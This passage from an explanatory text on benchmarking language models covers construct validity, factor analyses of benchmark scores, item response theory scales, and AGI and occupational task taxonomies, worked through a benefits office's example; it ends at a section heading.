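Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that makers of language-model benchmarks need Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks the causal account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Refusing to talk about reasoning until someone finds such an attribute would also, he argues, give up a useful way of describing and predicting what models do. Messick and Kane avoid that problem but, in his view, offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. This is consistent with his work with Zezulka, which also requires a theory of the construct when a claim is about something as abstract as reasoning.

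In his procedure, the benchmark maker starts with a network before writing any questions. For reasoning he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is one of the broad capabilities, and its tasks include continuing number sequences and judging logical arguments. The maker then builds a test for each task and checks that it agrees with independently built tests of the same task. If people will use the scores to choose a model for a job such as filling in tax forms, the maker should also check that models with higher scores do that job better. This last kind of evidence is weak for agents. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft NIST guidance, cites a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark results and outcomes in deployment.

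The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. In Freiesleben's example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If either prediction fails, the tests or the theory must change.

Borsboom and colleagues had objected that networks can rarely define a psychological term unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may have been too sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas an evaluator can easily run one model on many more benchmarks. But the extra results may add less information than expected, because if newer models are better at nearly everything, scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence will rise together even when the tests measure different things. Evaluators would have to compare models of similar overall strength to tell the two abilities apart.

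It is also unclear why a theory of human abilities should fit language models. Freiesleben chooses one because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect what they would expect of a person. He cites studies suggesting that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory doesn't predict, and says that researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but if researchers blamed the benchmarks for every misfit, no result could count against the theory. He does allow researchers to revise the network, but by his own account this would change the meaning of "reasoning". Buyers could then no longer rely on the expectations that led him to start with the human theory.

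His argument is strongest on the modest point that no further result could show the vendor's claim to be false unless the vendor says what else a good reasoner should be able to do. Cronbach and Meehl add that different users of a test must accept much the same network. If by "reasoning" the vendor means drawing conclusions from stated rules, and the office also means noticing what a tenant forgot to mention, the same evidence can convince one and not the other.

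The office may not need the construct. Cronbach and Meehl require construct validation only when no outcome or defined set of tasks adequately measures the quality. The office can define its set of tasks as the letters it receives, draw a random sample of them and have clerks mark the replies. It then needs only the first inference, from the sampled letters to the rest, as long as the mix of letters and the rules stay the same.

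### What benchmark makers do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) audits how benchmark makers support their claims. The audit began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

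| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some questions by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 53.4 percent is a generous count, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers also considered nearly half of the definitions contested. Their judgments were uncertain too. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the large gaps they reveal.

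The audit excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it stops at 2024. More recent work suggests that the habits persist. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) still describes a single accuracy figure, with no estimate of uncertainty, as the usual summary of a benchmark result. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

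Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. To support conclusions about questions beyond the test, they advise benchmark makers to sample questions systematically, check for contamination and report uncertainty. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators, for example, will contain convenient numbers, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles awkward ones. Makers should also separately test skills such as following an output format, and document what they changed when they reuse an older dataset. The other three recommendations concern the construct. Makers should define it and say what the definition excludes, study the errors that models make, and justify their choice of tasks and scoring rule.

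Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. GSM8K's creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Since a wrong answer could come from a failure of either, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem demands of each skill. They also ask for more clarity when people interpret a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

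## Grouping results by how scores vary together

Freiesleben's benchmark maker decides what reasoning is before writing any tests, but other researchers start from the scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on another, the two tests may depend on the same ability. The psychologist Charles Spearman reasoned this way in 1904, after noticing that people who scored well on one mental test usually scored well on very different ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models. He notes that in people the largest shared component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores.

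### Factor analysis on five models

Suppose the benefits office gives four tests of its own to five models and records the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Benefit rules | Deadlines | Summaries | Plain English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 54 | 60 | 47 | 45 |
| W | 59 | 47 | 62 | 70 |
| X | 57 | 57 | 84 | 72 |
| Y | 63 | 75 | 78 | 86 |
| Z | 92 | 86 | 79 | 77 |

The correlation between two tests x and y is

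r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. For benefit rules and deadlines this is 774/954, or 0.81. Summaries and plain English correlate at 0.85. Either of the rules tests correlates with either of the writing tests at only 0.44.

A factor is an unobserved variable that would account for such correlations. Factor analysis writes each score, measured in standard deviations from the average, as

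z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + ε,

where each f is the model's standing on one factor and ε is whatever is peculiar to that test. The λs are the test's loadings, which express how strongly the test depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor, plus the product of their loadings on the second, and so on.

One factor fits the office's table badly. If every test had a loading of 0.8 on it, every pair would correlate at 0.64, which is too low for similar tests and too high for different ones. Two factors fit much better if all four tests load at about 0.8 on the first, and the second has loadings of 0.43 for the rules tests and −0.45 for the writing tests. With these loadings, benefit rules and deadlines should correlate at 0.79² + 0.43² = 0.81, and benefit rules and summaries at 0.79 × 0.80 − 0.43 × 0.45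 = 0.44.

Another description fits the scores equally well. It has one factor for rules, with loadings of 0.90, and one for writing, with loadings of 0.92, and the two factors correlate at 0.53. Statisticians call switching between such descriptions a rotation. Although it would be natural to call the first factor in the original description general ability, we can't tell from the scores whether the models differ in one general ability plus a leaning towards rules or writing, or in two correlated abilities.

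### How many factors to keep

Analysts usually choose the number of factors by looking at eigenvalues. Software finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then the next such combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Statisticians call these combinations principal components, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one of them. The office's four eigenvalues are 2.71, 0.95, 0.19 and 0.15. They add up to 4, the number of tests, so the first component accounts for 68 percent of the variation and the second for 24 percent.

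Kaiser's rule keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variation than a single test does. It would keep one factor here, but an analyst who wants to account for at least 85 percent of the variation would keep two. Parallel analysis keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size. Principal component analysis includes variation specific to each test, while factor analysis covers only variation the tests share, so the percentages reported for the two methods measure different things.

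Suppose the office adds a spelling test and all five models score 100 percent. The scores don't vary, so the formula for the correlation gives zero divided by zero and the test has to be left out. The same happens with a test that every model fails completely. Krakauer describes how real benchmarks drop out of such analyses in this way as the leading models approach full marks. Factors describe how models differ, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no factor, even if the office needs it. A list of factors therefore can't be read as a list of what the models can do.

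### Three factors, one or eight

Many leaderboards list benchmarks as if each measured an uncorrelated ability, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive. Researchers who tested it found that scores mostly correlate positively, but they disagreed about how many factors explain the correlations. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first such studies. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a far larger sample of models, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of tests.

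| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the structure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | A balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling, reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Groupings based on a theory of human abilities | One general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85 percent threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |

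These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them. Maimon and colleagues required uncorrelated factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, explains that when tests share a strong general factor, this requirement spreads the shared variation over artificially independent factors, so none of them can dominate. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

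Each study has weaknesses. The three-factor model fitted poorly. Its fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90, although a second statistical method gave much the same factors. The eight factors were stable when Maimon and colleagues removed 30 percent of the models at random, but the average of a model's eight skill scores correlated less with people's preferences between chatbots (a rank correlation of 0.73) than a plain average of its test scores did (about 0.86). Many of the 3,862 uploaded models that Ilić and Gignac started with were near copies, so they had to decide which were distinct enough to count separately. They got similar results when they loosened their rules and included more models.

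Later analyses mostly favour one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for almost 70 percent, though parallel analysis allowed up to three. The number of factors that gave the best predictions varied by setting.

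Researchers also have to name the factors, and a name can suggest more than the tests support. Two of the tests with the highest loadings on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor were BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Maimon and colleagues found that a mathematics test and a test of faithful summaries shared a factor, which they named "precision and fidelity". An office that bought a model for its high "reasoning" score would need to check which tests produced it.

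### Model size as a hidden cause

Larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so size alone could make scores rise together. Kearns examined this with 4,395 models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult language and logic tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation. Model size, measured by number of weights, accounted for 47 percent of the differences in models' scores on this factor.

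Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which treats size as an influence on the abilities and replaces each score p with, roughly, ln(p / (1 − p)). This transformation stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 60. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation.

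Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size. The comparison models only partly support this. When the scores were rescaled but size was left out, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, so rescaling accounted for nearly all of the change in the split. The new factors were also still related to size. Adding size did improve measures that balance fit against complexity. The structured model also had a smaller average error than a rival method when predicting held-out groups of questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

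In a simpler calculation, Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the tendency of scores to rise together, but much of it remains. Size also can't easily explain why Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling, the prediction of the next piece of text.

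### Release date and tests of economic work

Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Zhu took the data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, where one operator runs all the tests. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones, which imitate paid work such as professional writing and banking procedures. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that a general score misses. Only 96 configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks, and the main findings are based on those.

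Parallel analysis supported one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu still had to extract three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor always accounts for 100 percent of the variation that the extracted factors explain. The first of the three accounted for 74.5 percent.

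A curve based on release date alone accounted for half of the differences between configurations on this factor. Zhu then subtracted a linear time trend from every score and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6 percent, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The margin of error ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date is clearly related to the general factor, but these results don't establish how much of the factor it explains.

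Adjusting scores for a model's age or size also removes real differences in ability, because newer models benefit from better data and training methods, and larger ones may be able to do more. The adjusted scores are useful for the narrower purpose of comparing models of the same age or size. A buyer choosing between two products released this month needs that comparison more than evidence that both are better than last year's.

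The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Even after the adjustment for date, parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu forced the software to extract three, all four economic benchmarks loaded substantially on the same factor, but so did a hard coding test and a test of broad knowledge.

### Why prediction gave a different verdict

Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. One set of predictions used the average of the 11 scores and the other used three factors extracted from them. Zhu tested the predictions only on configurations not used to fit the formula.

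With ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and penalizes large weights, the average accounted for 77.1 percent of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors for 80.8 percent. Using the three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, using the three factors raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18.

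There is reason to give the linear result more weight, because the linear methods predicted better overall and 96 configurations are few for fitting tree models with several inputs. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method for this comparison. The gain is best read as a property of the scores under linear prediction, not as proof that several abilities exist.

The two tests can disagree because their standards differ. A factor has to account for more shared variation than random data would, whereas a small improvement in prediction counts if it is consistent enough. For the office's five models, the second eigenvalue is 0.95, which fails Kaiser's rule. Yet the average of the other three tests, on a common scale, accounts for only 44 percent of the variation in deadline scores, while a formula that weights the rules test and the writing tests separately accounts for 67 percent. A more flexible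 formula always fits the data it was built on at least as well, which is why Zhu tested predictions on new cases.

Using several factors also improved the linear predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. So the gain isn't evidence of a special competence at economic work, though it does support publishing the scores separately instead of only an overall index. Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks partly from the other three, which are similar to it. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

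### Items and models on one scale

Factor analysis usually begins with scores on whole tests. Item response theory begins with answers to single items and uses the curve σ(a(θ − b)), with θ for ability and b for difficulty. For multiple-choice questions, a common version adds a chance c of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

With four options c is 0.25, so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty gets it right 62.5 percent of the time.

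Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. An item that strong models miss gets a high difficulty, and a model that answers difficult items correctly gets a high ability. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, provided the tests or the models overlap enough. For example, a model that scores 60 percent on hard questions can rank above one that scores 70 percent on easy questions.

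Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date. They write a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. Adding the same number to every C and D would change no prediction, so someone has to choose a zero. They chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, and also set its steepness to 1.

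They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit gave GPT-5 a value of 2.65 and GPT-4o a value of 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 79 percent and GPT-4o 39 percent. Newer models have passed both, but the same calculation applies to them.

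A single number leaves out what a model is especially good or bad at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second component of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". The scale also depends on how benchmark makers group questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions roughly twice the weight.

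### A scale built from other models

The results of all these methods depend on which models are in the sample. In the office's table, model V was so weak at both summaries and plain English that leaving it out lowers the correlation between the two from 0.85 to 0.37.

The objection is more serious for language models than for people. Kearns observes that companies may release only models that did well in private tests, and that the models on offer change quickly. Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and train many of them on overlapping text. His results suggest that the structure may have changed. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64 percent for models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He treats the change as provisional because the earlier group had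 only eight models and the later one only four.

A scale can still be useful for the models it covers. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62 percent for single benchmarks with enough data. The scale also ranked well-known models sensibly.

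Predictions are less reliable when new kinds of models appear. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models spread quickly. Evaluators can re-estimate the scale as new models appear, or try to define its units by what the test items require instead of by how other models scored.

To predict how many of its letters will be right from a model's capability of 2.65, the benefits office also needs D and α for those letters. It could estimate them by treating the letters as another benchmark and testing several models on them. It could then use the formula to predict a new model's success rate from its published capability. That prediction would be good enough to decide which models to try first, but the office would still have to test the one it chose, because that model might be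 unusually bad at housing support.

### Breadth of success without a hidden trait

A dominant factor doesn't prove that models have a single inner ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, independent, equally important skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, without any general ability. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern from the claim that one capacity causes it.

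Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think evaluators should drop the hidden trait altogether. They define generality as expected success over a range of tasks:

E(M) = Σ q(t) · f(t),

where q(t) is the share of task t in the range and f(t) is the model's success at it. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can aim for good results in all three sports without believing in "athletic intelligence", and without assuming that those sports will always be the ones that matter.

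The definition lets evaluators observe generality, but they still have to choose the tasks and their shares, and a developer selling to everyone has no obvious mix to use. The average alone also gives no information about performance on tasks outside the range. A factor or a capability score can help predict that performance if the new tasks resemble the old ones, and evaluators can use it this way without believing that it measures a cause of the scores.

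Dhar and colleagues accept that an average isn't enough, since one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They plot success against difficulty and propose a second measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale. But if one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and another everything up to difficulty 4, the second gets the lower generality score because its successes are more spread out, even though it can do everything the first can. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar strength.

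## Grouping results by lists of tasks and abilities

To calculate the average that Dhar and colleagues propose, evaluators need a list of tasks and a weight for each. They often borrow a list, or taxonomy, from psychology or labour statistics.

The choice of list affects what people learn from the same results. Suppose the benefits assistant's vendor has three tests of 100 questions each. The assistant gets 95 percent on quoting rules, 90 percent on calculating amounts and 40 percent on spotting missing facts. If the vendor groups all three under "benefits correspondence", the average is 75 percent. If it groups the first two under "knowledge of benefits" and puts the third under "reasoning", it can advertise 92.5 percent for knowledge, but the 40 percent appears separately as the score for reasoning.

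Gaps in the testing are also visible only when the tests are compared with a list of tasks or abilities. A list that included social understanding would show that nobody tested how the assistant writes to a distressed tenant, while a list of the town's benefits might show that no question was about disability payments. Readers also use a category's name to judge which untested tasks the result applies to. The vendor could label the same 100 questions "reasoning" or "incomplete housing claims". Readers would take a score of 40 percent under the first label as a warning about tax appeals too, but under the second as a warning about housing claims only.

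### Abilities from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, the account of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends for reasoning benchmarks. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one standard version of CHC theory and explains that the AGI categories leave out six physical or sensory ones.

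Each of the remaining ten abilities is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
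| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scheme specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of items. People grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders can reach different totals.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists a different set of ten abilities. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and speed aren't separate categories. The paper leaves out speed because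 it depends partly on hardware and networks, but DeepMind's researchers want evaluators to measure it in every category.

They also propose a different way of scoring. They want several private tests for each ability, checked by an outside party, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education to take the same tests under the same conditions. A system's score is the share of those people it outperforms. An assistant that beat 620 of 1,000 adults at reasoning would be at the 62nd percentile, but it might still reason worse than every clerk in the benefits office. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon to build evaluations for the framework.

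In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, published its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, vision and physical manipulation. Each scale has five levels, with human-equivalent ability at the top, and experts judge from published evidence which level AI has reached. The ratings are for the state of the art, so the benefits office couldn't look up its assistant in them. They are more useful to a government deciding what schools should teach.

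### Tasks from the world of work

O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks people do in each occupation, with ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it to build *GDPval*, a benchmark for OpenAI of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output, and in each sector chose the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that the work was mostly digital. They used GPT-4o to classify each O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by the ratings, were digital.

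People with at least four years' experience in an occupation then wrote the benchmark's tasks from their own work and matched each task to O\*NET's list. Other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in 2025, to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6 percent of the time.

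The O\*NET list lets researchers count what the 220 tasks leave out. The tasks covered 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills but only 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that the researchers compared them with. Choosing occupations by total pay also favours large and well-paid ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues more generally that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to score the answers as right or wrong. GDPval partly avoids this by using expert judges, but Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires personal data, extensive unwritten know-how, proprietary software or communication between people.

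Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses the same occupational list to classify actual use. A language model reads samples of people's conversations with Claude and assigns them to O\*NET tasks. The index therefore includes work that no benchmark maker thought of, but it mainly measures how often people bring a task to Claude. People may often use a model for work it does badly, and an employer's ban may keep them from using it much for work it does well.

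### One letter in five schemes

Dana, the tenant with a second job, writes to ask whether she is still entitled to housing support. To draft a reply, the assistant must read her letter, find the rule, add up her wages, apply the income limit and explain the result.

In the AGI scheme, this involves reading comprehension, writing and English usage (3 points each), arithmetic and deduction (2 each) and avoiding made-up facts (4). GPT-5 got 13 of these 17 points, or 76 percent, well above its overall 57 percent. But it got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, and making up facts is the failing most likely to put a nonexistent deadline in Dana's letter.

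| Scheme | Where the reply belongs | What a good result would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Reading, writing, arithmetic, deduction, accurate recall | The model has general abilities that the reply requires |
| Google DeepMind | Language comprehension, legal and financial knowledge, reasoning, text generation, social cognition | The system outperforms a stated share of adults at each of these |
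| OECD | Language, problem solving, knowledge | AI in general has reached a certain level |
| O\*NET, as used in GDPval | Answering applicants' questions about benefits | Experts often find the model's work as good as a professional's |
| Economic Index | The same O\*NET task | People use Claude for this kind of work |

The GDPval row looks closest to what the office wants to know. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models approached parity with experts on tasks from the government sector. But Dana's letter would fall outside the benchmark because it contains personal data. It may also be too short, since the researchers had a model flag tasks that looked like five minutes' work, and half of the 220 tasks took a professional five hours or more. A vendor that quoted the government result to the office would be applying it to a kind of task that the benchmark excludes.

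None of the five results would show that the assistant answers such letters correctly under this year's rules. DeepMind's researchers say ability tests can help explain failures and guide improvements, but can't replace tests of the work a system will do in deployment.

### Skill lists written by models

A category like "reasoning" or "answering applicants' questions" is too broad to show a developer what to fix. Researchers can get a more specific list of skills by prompting a strong model to write out a solution to each test item and label the skill used at each step. For Dana's letter, the labels might include "finding an income limit", "adding weekly and monthly wages" and "noticing a missing start date". Software then merges similar labels and calculates a success rate for each skill across all the items that use it, even if they come from different benchmarks.

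In 2024 Moayeri and colleagues did this for about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks. The overall accuracies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differed by only 0.4 points. But Gemini was on average 18 percent more accurate than the other two at calculating molar mass, and 19 percent less accurate at applying constitutional law. When the researchers sent each new item to the model that had done best on the skills the item required, accuracy rose by about 3 percent, so the differences were not just due to chance in the items used to find them.

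Individual entries in such a list are less trustworthy. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 80 percent on each of 400 skills, each tested with 25 items. By chance, it will score 60 percent or lower on about seven of them. An evaluator who reports only the weakest skills would report mostly noise, and should retest those skills on new items. The skill names also describe how the labelling model would solve an item, and the model under test may solve it differently.

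Patwardhan and colleagues instead built a list from failures, by grouping the reasons experts gave for preferring one piece of work to another. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Black squares had appeared in more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced. Prompting it to inspect its files before submitting them eliminated the squares, and a set of changes that included this prompt made experts prefer its work 5 percentage points more often. Developers could not have identified this fix from a low score for "producing documents".

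### What OpenAI's average hides

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well AI agents did on work that the company's researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. A manager who relied on the 46 percent figure would greatly underestimate the agents on the first kind of work and overestimate them on the second.

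The two narrower figures aren't components of the 46 percent. They cover 1 August to 18 October, and EconoTimes gives no task length for them. But they differ enough that the mix of tasks matters as much as the mix of letters did in the two towns. If a laboratory gave its agents only coding at first and later made monitoring 39 percent of their work, its average would rise from 25 to 46 percent (0.39 × 79 + 0.61 × 25) even if the agents didn't improve.

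OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so the doubling does not measure improvement alone. The company could reduce this problem by recording a success rate for each type of task in both months and weighting both sets of rates by March's mix of tasks. Some of the problem would remain, because researchers may also have learned which tasks within a type were worth delegating.

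Other companies' averages are also hard to compare. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in an index of Anthropic's own AI research and development, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of its research work, whereas OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, so we can't tell from these figures whose models are better at research.

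### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and studies that looked for factors in models' scores found between one and eight. DeepMind's researchers expect that some human categories will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities that fit no human category. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so the researchers added "text perception" to their list.

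Memory is a harder case. GPT-5 got no points for storing new information over the long term, but products work around this by putting long documents in the prompt or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. DeepMind's researchers care about what a system can do, not how, and would test it with its built-in tools. They concede that this can spoil a test, since looking up a historical event doesn't show that the system remembers it.

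For the benefits assistant, looking up the rules is better than remembering them, because the office can replace an outdated regulation overnight. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long prompts don't scale to tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated context, and a claimant's three-year case would depend on far more. The human category of memory is useful here because it gives the office a reason to test the assistant on long cases, whether or not the assistant has anything like human memory.

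That is the best defence of ability lists in general. They help evaluators remember what to test, even where they don't explain well how models work. But a weakness that would severely limit a person may matter less in a model that has a workaround, so evaluators need separate evidence that an ability affects the model's work. DeepMind's researchers admit that most of this evidence doesn't exist yet.

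### Tasks that mix abilities

Occupational lists have the opposite fault. As with GSM8K's word problems, a mark for the whole of Dana's reply doesn't show which ability failed. Success at one occupational task is also an uncertain guide to success at another that needs a different mix of abilities. Even the same task, as O\*NET describes it, can be harder or easier depending on the instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42 percent of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

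Ability tests also mix abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that judging what another person believes requires general knowledge as well as reasoning, and that understanding a film requires hearing, sight and working memory. Separate scores can also make a combined task look easier than it is. If a letter takes four steps and the assistant has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it will complete all four correctly about 81 percent of the time. An office deciding whether to hand the letters over to the assistant needs the result for the whole task. A developer who wants to know why letters fail can mark the steps separately, or rate how much of each ability every letter requires, as the ADeLe scales do for test items.

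### Choosing the list to suit the result

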